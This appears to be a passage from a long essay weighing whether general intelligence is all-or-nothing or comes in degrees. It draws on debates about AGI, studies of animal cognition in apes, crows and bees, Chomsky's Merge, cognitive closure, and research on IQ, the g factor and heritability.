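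Hassabis moves too quickly from computing to learning in his reply. The office computer with its payroll program is also an approximate Turing machine, and strictly speaking, no program can learn everything computable. His point about chess is stronger, since a creature that can invent new games and build machines to play them is not specialised in the way Deep Blue was.

LeCun also co-wrote a fuller statement of his side, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the best example of it. It says that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is good only by human standards. In reply to Hassabis, it argues that even if brains are approximately Turing-universal, people with limited time, memory and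 attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It says we fail to notice this because we can't see our own blind spots.

One proposal is to replace AGI with a goal called "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system that met this goal could learn to outperform people at anything we can do, and could also learn useful tasks we can't do. The measure of progress would be how quickly a system acquires new skills. The proposal doesn't settle which tasks count as useful, so the scale is incomplete, but on this measure one system can clearly be more adaptable than another.

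Goldfeder and colleagues, like Deutsch, reserve the word "general" for a very demanding standard. Deutsch thinks people meet it, while Goldfeder and colleagues think nobody does. Part of this disagreement is about whether limits of time and memory should count. Deutsch thinks people can add to their speed and memory, so he could accept everything LeCun said about chess.

### Capacity and performance

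Someone who holds the binary view can accept all these measurements, because they measure performance, meaning what a system achieves with the time, memory, knowledge and motivation it has. The binary view concerns capacity, meaning what the system could achieve without those limits. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between "actual" and "potential" generality, and their experiments tested only the first. Chollet comes closer to capacity because he measures learning, but the speed of learning is a kind of performance too. Two systems might both be able to learn anything, even if one took a thousand times as long.

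Machines that check brackets show that the distinction is real. With one kind of bracket, a finite automaton with 100 states can follow nesting up to 98 deep, while a stack machine with room for only ten brackets on its stack fails at 11. The automaton would do far better on any test of performance. But if we give both machines unlimited memory, the automaton does no better than before, while the stack machine can handle any depth because its instructions already cover what to do with the extra room.

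Researchers can test people, animals and AI systems in a similar way by relaxing one limit at a time. They can give a person a notebook, an animal more practice or a program more memory. If errors keep shrinking, the system was probably short of resources. If performance levels off however much help the system gets, the limit more likely lies in its design.

The pattern of failures can also help show whether a system is short of memory or lacks some ability. A system short of memory should fail on long problems on any subject, while one that lacks an ability should fail even on easy problems of certain kinds, and keep failing after someone has taught it the relevant facts. But a system may also fail an easy problem because it misunderstands the task. Legg and Hutter point out that researchers can't explain the goal of a test to an animal, so the animal has to work out what the task is as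 well as how to do it.

Success can also be misleading, because a system may have memorised the answers or its makers may have built them in. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its makers have seen before. Even then, correct answers can't prove that a capacity is unlimited, because a large enough automaton could give the same finite set of answers.

The best evidence would be the program itself. We can read the stack machine's instructions and prove that it will handle any depth if it has enough memory. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes a measure of generalisation that averages a program's performance over a range of possible inputs, including ones the agent has never faced. But nobody can yet write out the program a human brain runs, so we have to test people indirectly.

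Those tests are fair only if defenders of the binary view say in advance how much help should be enough. Otherwise, they could blame every failure on too little time, memory, knowledge or interest, and no result would count against their view.

Capacity might also come in degrees, as it would for explainers that erase their work after different numbers of steps. If real animals and machines levelled off at many different points despite ample time, memory and teaching, the graded view would be right about capacity as well as performance. On the binary view, some systems should level off early, others should keep improving for as long as anyone can test them, and none should fall in between.

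## Do animals have some general intelligence?

Many animals learn new skills, use tools and copy one another, which makes them natural candidates for partly general intelligence. If generality comes in degrees, some species should have part of what people have and be able to use it on problems their ancestors never met. Deutsch holds that no animal explains anything, and that everything clever an animal does must come from inherited programs or from kinds of learning that need no understanding.

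### How gorillas eat nettles

Mountain gorillas in Rwanda eat a stinging nettle in several stages. A gorilla pulls a stem within reach, strips off the leaves, twists away the stalks, picks out debris and folds the leaves into a packet that keeps most of the stings off its lips. *Complex Leaf-Gathering Skills of Mountain Gorillas (Gorilla g-beringei)* (1993) reports that individuals differ in their exact movements and in how they use each hand, but organise the stages in the same way. This suggested that young gorillas copy the plan of the technique and work out the movements themselves. *Estimating the Complexity of Animal Behaviour* (Byrne, Corp and Byrne, 2001) used information theory to gauge the complexity of a similar skill, eating thistles, in 38 gorillas.

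The psychologist Richard Byrne argued in *Imitation as behaviour parsing* (2003) that an animal may be able to copy a plan without knowing what each stage is for, because planned behaviour contains statistical regularities that an observer can pick up. Suppose a young gorilla watches its mother eat nettles hundreds of times. She always strips the leaves before she folds them, but she may scratch herself at any point. She repeats the stripping until her hand is full, and she skips the cleaning when there is no debris. From these patterns, the young gorilla could learn which actions belong to the technique, which of them repeat and which are optional, without knowing what its mother intends or why folding the leaves helps.

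Deutsch cites Byrne's paper to support his claim that apes imitate using "inborn hacks", which he thinks can copy only very simple behaviour. In *The Evolution of Creativity*, chapter 16 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he says that an ape already knows, without being able to say so, one meaning for each action it can copy. On his account, the ape links the actions by statistics and never discovers how one helps another to work, whereas a child learning to make fire has to discover this.

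Byrne's account supports the claim that apes can copy without understanding. But Deutsch also says that nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for, and Byrne's paper suggests the opposite. This disagreement also affects Deutsch's history of our species, because he infers from early humans' clothes and campfires that they were already creating explanations. If statistics are enough for learning a complex skill, early humans might have passed down some of the skills for making clothes and fires without any explanations.

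Byrne also thought that parsing behaviour might be a necessary step towards recognising intentions and causes. His later book, *Evolving Insight*, proposes that such understanding evolved twice in our ancestry. On this view, parsing gives apes and people a "pretty good" understanding, and only people have a deeper kind, which depends on language. This is a sharp break of a sort between people and apes, but apes still have some understanding.

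We also don't know how much apes copy. Tennie, Hedwig and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Study of Nettle Feeding in Captive Gorillas*, tested Byrne's claim and found that captive gorillas, even those that had never eaten nettles, went through the same four stages as wild ones: getting the plant, gathering the leaves, processing them and putting them in the mouth. Each gorilla may therefore invent the technique for itself. The test's weakness is that these stages are so broad that almost any way of eating a nettle would fit them. A more detailed comparison found that two populations of gorillas dealt with the stings in consistently different ways, which is easier to explain if gorillas learn from one another.

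Apes imitate less well than children. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, children begin to copy sounds, gestures, actions and conventions accurately between the ages of 8 and 16 months, while apes tend to reach the same goal in their own way. There is little evidence that apes copy wholly new actions. In the one study that could trace an ape's history over many years, every gesture that looked new was one the ape had made before.

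Some cases are awkward for Deutsch, though. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* describes healthy chimpanzees that took up a disabled animal's method of scratching itself with a woody vine, and argues that they did more than select a familiar action. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* mentions a young chimpanzee that acted out the movements of nut-cracking while it watched an older one at work, although it had neither a hammer nor a nut. Apes seem to have a narrower and less accurate version of children's ability to imitate. The graded view predicts this, and Deutsch's view also allows it, provided that all the copying is statistical.

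### The cat and the door handle

Patel challenged Deutsch with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door. The cat has never seen another cat do this, and people don't open doors that way. Patel thought the cat had a theory that turning the handle would open the door, and tested it by jumping. If so, the cat has at least a limited form of creativity.

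Deutsch replied that animals constantly cope with situations they have never been in before. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has to find its way round a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever seen. Its genes contain a program that turns what the wolf sees into suitable behaviour, rather than instructions to go left or right at particular trees. This program is far more sophisticated than anything in robotics. He could easily imagine that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch would also work on a door handle. But animals can't tell stories. People round a campfire can tell each other about a wolf that nearly ate them. This takes much less sophisticated programming than running away from a wolf, but Deutsch counts it as creative in the same way as forming an explanation.

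Patel found it hard to imagine how a cat's ancestors could have acquired the genetic knowledge that jumping on a metal rod makes a plank swing open. Deutsch suggested that those ancestors might have needed very sophisticated programs for getting through undergrowth. He contrasted the cat with a dog stuck in a bush, which can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of briefly making things worse to escape.

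Deutsch denies that the wolf is creative partly because the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. This can't be what separates wolves from people. In his essay on artificial minds, he says that we lose nothing by assuming that a truly creative program is deterministic. Two copies of such a program with the same memories would also do the same thing in the same circumstances.

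Deutsch's remark about the dog is also hard to refute. If a dog backed further into a bush in order to get out, that might show that it had the missing concept, but Deutsch adds that an animal's programming could easily include this trick if its ancestors had often needed it. He could therefore say that the dog only had a better program than he thought, and he could say the same of a cat that opened a sliding door, undid a bolt or worked out a lock. No behaviour of a cat at a door could refute him unless he said beforehand what an inherited program can't do. By his own standard, this explanation is a poor one, because it is as easy to vary as the story of Demeter's grief.

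Patel's reading has a similar problem, because we can describe any successful action as a theory that passed a test, even a bacterium's swim towards sugar. A third explanation is learning by trial and error, which needs neither a theory nor a special program. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. Their escape times fell gradually over repeated trials, which suggested to him that they had found the answer by accident and slowly learned to repeat it.

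Experimenters could distinguish between some of these possibilities by letting a cat learn to open a door, then replacing the door with a transparent one whose handle visibly isn't connected to the latch. A cat that had formed a habit should jump on the handle anyway, while one that understood the latch might try something else. Deutsch could still credit the cat that tried something else with a program for recognising loose branches, but he would have to make up a new program for each new result.

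He might reply that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, since he says the same of computer programs. That is consistent, but it means he can't use animals' behaviour as evidence for the binary view either. His general claim about animals is easier to challenge than his reading of the cat, because he has said that animals can't tell stories. He would find it hard to dismiss an ape that made up new stories in sign language.

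### Relations between relations

In 2008 the cognitive scientists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued more broadly that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not only in degree as Darwin had claimed. In their view, many animals notice relations between things they can perceive, but only people reason about relations between relations.

Suppose an animal sees two identical circles and then has to choose between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a square and a triangle. The squares are the right answer because they match each other, as the circles do. Pigeons and baboons can learn an easier task, telling a display of 16 identical pictures from one of 16 different pictures. But their accuracy fell when the displays contained fewer pictures, whereas an animal with a concept of sameness should need only two. Penn and his colleagues concluded that the animals were responding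 to how varied the displays looked.

This is better evidence than the cat, because it tests a specific ability and rules out a specific short cut. It also left the claim open to refutation. In 2015 researchers reported that two hooded crows trained only to match identical items passed tests like the one with the circles and squares without further training. Two birds don't refute a theory about all animals, and its defenders can look for another short cut. But if the result holds up, these crows have part of an ability that was supposed to be unique to humans.

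However, Penn and his colleagues don't quite hold the binary view. They describe the break as a difference in how closely minds approximate an ideal symbol-manipulating system, and an approximation can be better or worse.

### Could a species have half of language?

The closest parallel to Deutsch's jump to universality comes from linguistics. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that human language rests on a single operation, Merge, which forms a set from two items. From "the" and "book" it makes {the, book}, and by adding "bought" it makes {bought, {the, book}}. Each result can go into a further set, so there is no limit to the number of expressions a speaker could form.

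Berwick and Chomsky think that only people have Merge and that it came from a small rewiring of the brain, probably caused by one mutation. They can't easily see how else it could have happened, because "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield." The biologist Richard Dawkins endorsed the argument, saying there is no such thing as half-recursion. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) argues that Merge also explains why language is so recent and has changed so little.

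In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) call this the "no half-Merge fallacy". Merge describes what a speaker's mind computes. We can't infer from a simple description how neurons carry out the computation, or how many genetic changes it took to build them. Martins and Boeckx say the same fallacy would imply that counting and walking on two legs each began with one mutation, since it is hard to imagine half of either.

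Martins and Boeckx also doubt that Merge is a single ability. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "cat" and "escaped" encloses the link between "dog" and "chased", like one pair of brackets inside another. In some Swiss German sentences, the links cross instead. A machine with one stack can process enclosed links, but crossing links can require a more powerful machine. Martins and Boeckx suggest that our ancestors could have acquired the abilities to handle enclosed and crossing links at different times, perhaps thousands of years apart.

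Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that this comparison with machines is irrelevant because it concerns words in a fixed order, whereas Merge forms sets, which have no order. They say the supposed stages are both special cases of Merge. One requires two separate items, and the other requires an item and a part of that item. Since each adds a condition, plain Merge is simpler than either, so a theory that starts with the special cases needs strong evidence.

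That is a reasonable defence of Merge as a single operation. But Berwick and Chomsky agree that we can't infer the number of evolutionary steps from an ability's formal simplicity, and that many steps came before Merge. So the argument can't show that the rest of the mind changed all at once. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* disputes even the unity of Merge, arguing that linguists have combined several separable properties in it. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* describes a rival account, in which human syntax developed gradually from abilities that other animals use to process sequences.

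de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, examined the odds. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most about 15,000. If a mutation appears in one person and gives its carriers a proportion s more offspring, its chance of spreading to everyone is roughly:

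chance of spreading = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (s = 1) has about a 49% chance of spreading once it has appeared. One that adds 1% has about a 1% chance, so the large mutation is about fifty times as likely to spread. But this doesn't make up for how rare mutations with enormous benefits are. When de Boer and colleagues combined the probabilities of appearing and spreading, the most likely history was a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

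So Merge might be all or nothing even if the brain that runs it evolved gradually. An animal without Merge would lack unlimited language, but it could still be good at solving unfamiliar problems that don't require Merge.

### The same tests for apes and children

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities, or working out from a noise which cup held something. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze, or understanding what a person was trying to do.

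| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If the children simply had more general intelligence than the apes, they should have done better on both kinds of test. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that people evolved special social skills, which let children learn everything else from those around them. This counts against the simplest graded view, that species differ only in how much they have of one all-purpose ability. However, the experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

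Deutsch can explain the pattern fairly well. He thinks people first used their creativity to copy one another, and apes do badly at learning by watching. He would also say that a young child has hardly begun to use its abilities, so equal scores needn't mean equal capacity. But the physical tests, in which chimpanzees matched children on a varied set of problems, still need an explanation. Chimpanzees have either some general ability or many special ones, and we can't tell which from an average score.

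### One ability or many?

To choose between those possibilities, researchers often ask whether an animal that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. People show this pattern, which psychologists summarise with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. This factor accounts for about half of the variation in people's performance, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024).

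Researchers have looked for something similar in many other species. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave a broad range of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a *g* factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds, typically accounting for around 40% of the variation. It adds that the cause may differ between species. Animals may do well on many tests because they form associations quickly, whereas people may work out rules.

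The results for chimpanzees are less clear. *A Modular Mind?* cites a later study by Herrmann's group, which compared individuals on 15 kinds of physical and social task and found that one factor wasn't enough to explain the chimpanzees' scores. It also cites a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, which differed on particular kinds of task but not in general ability.

In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and his colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests. The average was only 0.185, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. They took this as fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warned that the usual statistical methods can produce a general factor even when none exists.

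Suppose animals take six tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.185. In a very large sample, the first factor would account for (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6 of the variation, or 32%. But if only 20 animals took six unrelated tests, chance correlations would produce a first factor of about the same size on average. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that earlier searches for a single factor typically tested fewer than 20 animals. In three of those searches, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25.

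Even a strong *g* factor wouldn't show that an animal is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that *g* describes differences within a population, not how general any one member is. Among identical pocket calculators, those with weak batteries would do worse at addition, division and square roots alike. A single factor would then explain nearly all the variation, even though none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. In animals, poor health, hunger or nerves might likewise lower performance on every task. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but calls it only a statistical construct until other evidence shows what it measures.

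Differences between species are more relevant to whether general intelligence comes in degrees. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland used published reports on 62 primate species to count how often each species had invented something, learned from others, used tools, dug out or opened up hidden food, or deceived another animal. After they adjusted for factors such as how much each species had been studied, species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other four. Species with higher combined scores also had larger brains and learned better in the laboratory. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

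This pattern is some of the best evidence for the graded view. If each species had a separate set of special abilities, there would be no obvious reason for tool use to correlate with deception. Deutsch could answer that larger brains have room for more inherited programs of every kind. That would also explain the pattern, but he would have to accept that species differ by degrees in something that helps them with many kinds of problem.

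Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the field in 2017 and found the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted more tests of whether *g* measures it, especially in primates. They also pointed out that a skill can be specialised without being inborn. A person who learns to read eventually does it automatically, and a chimpanzee may do the same with a way of cracking nuts. An animal could therefore acquire many special abilities through a general ability to learn, so finding such abilities doesn't rule out general intelligence.

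### Weighing evidence and following a pretence

Some recent experiments test something closer to what Deutsch means by creativity. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf and her colleagues tested how chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda respond to conflicting clues. Each chimpanzee saw two boxes, one of which held food. It got a clue about one box and made a choice, then got a clue about the other and could choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing a rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds when the second clue was stronger than the first and to stick to their choice when it was weaker.

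An animal could do this by following the more vivid clue, so the researchers also discredited some of the evidence. For example, a chimpanzee that had chosen a box because it rattled might find out that the rattle came from a stone. The chimpanzees were then more willing to switch to the other box, even though nothing about it had changed. This suggests that they keep track of why they believe something, as well as what they believe.

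The graded view predicts results like this, because on that view some animals have parts of human reasoning. Deutsch would probably not have predicted this result, but he has a good reply. He holds that choosing among existing ideas isn't enough for creativity, and here the experimenters supplied both possibilities, so the chimpanzees criticised a guess without having to come up with one. The graded view would have stronger support if they could also discount misleading evidence about something other than food, such as which of two people to trust. Without such tests, we can't rule out that this is a special skill for foraging.

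Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported in *Science* in 2026 that the bonobo Kanzi could keep track of imaginary objects. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. He might have thought the cup held real juice, so the experimenters offered him a choice between a cup of real juice and one of pretend juice, and he usually chose the real juice. In a third test, with pretend grapes, he was correct 69% of the time.

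Listening to a story involves following a pretence, so this result counts against the view that animals have no such ability. But Kanzi followed the experimenter's game rather than inventing his own. He was also a single animal who grew up among people and learned to communicate with symbols, so we may learn little from him about other bonobos.

Deutsch accepts that an ape's brain could run a human mind, so he could say that the people who raised Kanzi gave him some software that wild bonobos lack. But Kanzi clearly didn't become a full universal explainer. If training can install part of the program, and that part lets an ape do some of what people do, then general intelligence comes in degrees.

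### Open-ended culture

Two studies published in 2024 challenged the belief that only people can learn from others what they couldn't have invented alone. In one, Alice Bridges and her colleagues gave bumblebees a box with sugar water inside. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned it nothing, before it could push a red one to reach the sugar water. No untrained colony solved the problem, even after up to 24 days. The researchers managed to train some bees, but only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Of 15 other bees that then spent time with these demonstrators, 5 learned to open the box without ever receiving the extra reward.

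Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and over the next three months another 14 learned the skill.

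A bee's brain has about a million cells, so the bees' success is evidence that a simple, specialised mechanism can be enough for learning what one couldn't invent. The chimpanzees' success therefore doesn't by itself show that they are partly general. Both results are compatible with Deutsch's view, because he already thinks that animals can copy without understanding. But they weaken any attempt to use this kind of learning to separate universal minds from the rest.

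The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning that there is no limit to the kinds of thing people can think of and pass on. Many researchers have held instead that human culture is special because it accumulates, with each generation adding to what it inherited, but Morgan and Feldman argue that this happens in other animals too. When a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to found a colony, for instance, she takes some of her mother's fungus with her, and ants have passed on these improving crops for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman suggest that the open-endedness of human culture may depend on our ability to put together long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Someone making breakfast, for example, has to fetch a bowl before pouring the milk, and may have to wash the bowl first.

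This is close to the binary view, since a culture either has a limit or doesn't. But a system can be unlimited without being universal. Tally marks can go on forever but record only numbers. The songs of a whale population might change endlessly without being about anything. To support Deutsch, human culture would have to be unlimited in every direction, and a list of things people have already thought of can't establish that.

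It is also unclear why animal cultures stop advancing where they do. The animals may be mentally unable to go further, or they may have too little memory, too few teachers or no reason to continue. Researchers could test this with a series of puzzle boxes, each with one more step than the last, and a trained demonstrator for every box. If chimpanzees kept learning longer sequences as the help increased, and macaques stopped sooner, the difference between animal culture and ours would look more like one of degree.

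## Are humans universal, and equally so?

Deutsch thinks that no truth is beyond human understanding, and that this is so for everyone whose brain is undamaged. Universality and equality are separate claims, because people might all have the same limits, or some people might be able to understand anything while others could not.

### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. *Cognitive Capacity* retells his example of a mystery for another species. Rats can learn to run very complicated mazes, but not one that requires them to turn right at every prime-numbered branch. People are mammals too, so presumably there are things we can't learn either.

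A person who had never heard of prime numbers might also get lost in this maze, but a teacher could explain them to her in an afternoon. A mystery for people would have to be something that no amount of teaching could make them understand. No human could test whether something is a mystery in this sense, because the teacher would have to understand the answer.

Chomsky also argues that abilities bring limits with them, just as the genes that give a human embryo arms keep it from growing wings. But a universal machine can compute every computable function, even though its table of instructions is fixed. So we can't tell whether our minds have limits just from the fact that they have an inborn structure.

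The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea of a mystery more precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. "Representational power is not all or nothing," he wrote. Monkeys may be able to understand things that are closed to rats, and humans things that are closed to monkeys.

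McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. He calls it Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought human minds were like this. Such a mind could never think of atoms, but it could notice that ice melts and wonder why, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. If this mind could also explain some of what it saw, it would be a partial explainer, which the binary view rules out.

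He suggests that how the brain produces consciousness is a mystery humans can't solve. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but sees only two ways we could find that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us cells and signals, and he argues that the concepts we invent to explain those will never lead us to experience. He also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experiences would tell us what echolocation feels like to a bat. We can't form a concept of that feeling because we have no such experience, so it seems we can't have the theory.

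The bat argument is open to doubt, because a scientist blind from birth might understand how the brain produces color vision without knowing what red looks like. Deutsch could also say that engineers might one day give a person the bat's equipment, as he says about people who lack the hardware for love.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. One is having a true theory of something, and the other is finding that theory intuitive. His arguments show at most that a true theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to us. People might still find and use it.

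This is a good objection to McGinn, but it doesn't help Deutsch much, since he claims that people can understand everything, not just that they can write down the right theory. Quantum mechanics may already be a theory that people can write down but not understand. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan writes that physicists accepted the theory because it works, and that most of them can't make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many universes. Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this explanation compelling.

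### Can every explanation be broken into small steps?

Rees made his comparison with chimpanzees while talking about aliens. According to Brahmand News, he said aliens "could be staring us in the face" without our recognizing them, because we are looking for something that shares our mathematics and technology. In a 2010 New Statesman essay, he predicted that we would reach our limits first with very complex systems, above all our own brains. He agreed that computers would help, but thought they might make discoveries by "brute force".

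In a reply that Eliason reproduces, Deutsch argues that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory, and that claiming a deeper barrier amounts to appealing to the supernatural. That charge doesn't fit McGinn, who insists that consciousness has a natural explanation and says only that our minds can't reach it. The point about memory also assumes that we can break any explanation into steps small enough to think about one at a time, since paper and computers can't help us understand it otherwise.

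Long multiplication works this way, because each step involves a couple of digits and the rest are on paper. But psychologists estimate that people can keep only about four items in mind at once, and some problems are hard to divide into steps that small. In 2005 Graeme Halford and his colleagues showed people graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on others. For example, how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones might depend on the flavor, and the effect of flavor might depend on whether the cakes have icing. The participants had experience with this kind of data, but they became slower and less accurate when the number of factors rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than guessing.

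People can often work around this limit by grouping parts into wholes, as Ruthenis points out, but this only works if the parts make sense on their own. If each part of an explanation depended on thousands of others at once, a person might be able to check every step without ever understanding why the whole was true.

Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Their proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. A patient person could follow any one of them, but many mathematicians complained that the proof didn't explain why four colors are enough. Deutsch can say that someone may yet find a better proof. But his view requires that there is always an explanation people can follow, and being able to store more steps on paper doesn't guarantee that.

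### Patel's challenge

Patel asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain whatever the smartest people can. Patel said that 21 to 24% of Americans score in the lowest band of a national survey of adult literacy and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch accepted that some people have such severe brain damage that they can't do what an ape can. But if a quarter of the population can't read a driving licence, he said, the cause is definitely software. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas. Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to emigrate two generations ago, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

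Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs. Deutsch answered that if good jobs required Mandarin, Hall would be stuck with low-level work, and people might wrongly blame his brain. Deutsch also thinks that people who can't read a licence may need to learn much more than reading. Someone who thinks in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn a large part of a new culture before quantum computing made sense.

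The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel. In 1993, Irwin Kirsch and his colleagues reported that 21 to 23% of adults scored in the lowest band, but that many of them could total an entry on a deposit slip. A quarter of those in this band were immigrants who may still have been learning English, 62% had left school without finishing, a third were 65 or older, and 19% had trouble seeing print. These groups overlap, but they show that a low score often has causes other than a limit on what someone could learn.

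In a later survey, 28% of American adults scored in the lowest bands in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. The population's genes can't have changed much in six years, although the mix of participants may have. None of this shows that everyone in the lowest band could learn quantum computing, because the surveys measured what people could do on the day.

### What mental tests have in common

Intelligence tests are a better source of evidence, because they include many kinds of task. The general factor in people's scores, *g*, also appears outside rich Western countries. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham analyzed 97 sets of test results from 31 non-Western countries. They found *g* in nearly all the sets, and the first factor accounted for about 46% of the variation on average.

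Interest alone doesn't easily explain this. Someone who loves words and hates puzzles should do well on vocabulary and badly on puzzles, so differences in interests should make people's scores uneven. Deutsch could answer that schools teach many of these skills together, and that some people care about school and others don't.

Differences in memory may be a better explanation. In 2005 Michael Kane and his colleagues combined data from more than 3,000 adults and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between reasoning ability and working memory, which holds the information we are thinking about. If the general factor mostly measures working memory, that fits the claim that everyone can eventually understand the same things, but it fits less well with Deutsch's further claim that our differences come from knowledge, culture and interest, except in cases of brain damage.

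The general factor may also have no single cause. Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed in 2006 that a general factor can arise if different abilities help one another to develop. For instance, a child with a good vocabulary learns more from books, and what she learns there helps with other tasks.

### Twins who grew up apart

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. His figure for twins is near the top of the range of published estimates. In the best-known study, published by Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues in 1990, the correlation was 0.69 on one widely used test and 0.78 on other measures. When the same person takes an IQ test twice, the scores typically correlate at about 0.9.

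Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that something about the child's appearance might affect that treatment. Identical twins look alike, so they would then get similar treatment even in different homes. Patel objected that parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that no researcher had identified. Deutsch said that parents take in a huge amount of information about their children without being aware of most of it.

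This is possible, but he doesn't say what the trait is or what treatment it leads to, so the explanation is as easy to vary as his account of the cat. The psychologist Nancy Segal tested a more definite version, in which the trait is appearance, by studying unrelated people who look alike. She found almost no resemblance in personality. She didn't show the same for IQ, but her result makes appearance a less likely explanation.

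### What heritability measures

Studies of separated twins are only one of several ways to estimate heritability, the share of the differences within a group that is associated with genetic differences. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker lists three others: comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, comparing adoptive siblings with biological ones, and looking for links between test scores and DNA.

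The heritability of IQ rises with age. In 2010 Claire Haworth and her colleagues combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated it at 41% at age nine, 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen. Adoption studies fit this pattern. Unrelated children raised in the same home have somewhat similar scores when young, but hardly resemble each other as adults. If a family's culture were the main reason people differ in IQ, the resemblance should last.

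Estimates from DNA are lower. In a 2018 study of about 270,000 people, Jeanne Savage and her colleagues attributed about 19% of the variation to common genetic variants. That figure leaves out the effects of rare variants, but twin studies may also overestimate the role of genes. In 2022 Laurence Howe and his colleagues estimated genetic effects by comparing siblings, which removes many differences between families. Their estimates were about 20% smaller than those from the usual comparisons for cognitive scores, and nearly 50% smaller for years of education.

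Heritability also depends on the environment. Suppose test scores in some country have a variance of 225, of which genetic differences account for 100 and everything else for 125. Heritability is 100/225, or 44%. If making all schools equally good reduced the 125 to 50, heritability would rise to 100/150, or 67%, although nobody's genes had changed. For the same reason, estimates from ordinary homes don't apply to extreme deprivation. Bouchard and his colleagues gave this warning about their own twins, few of whom grew up in real poverty.

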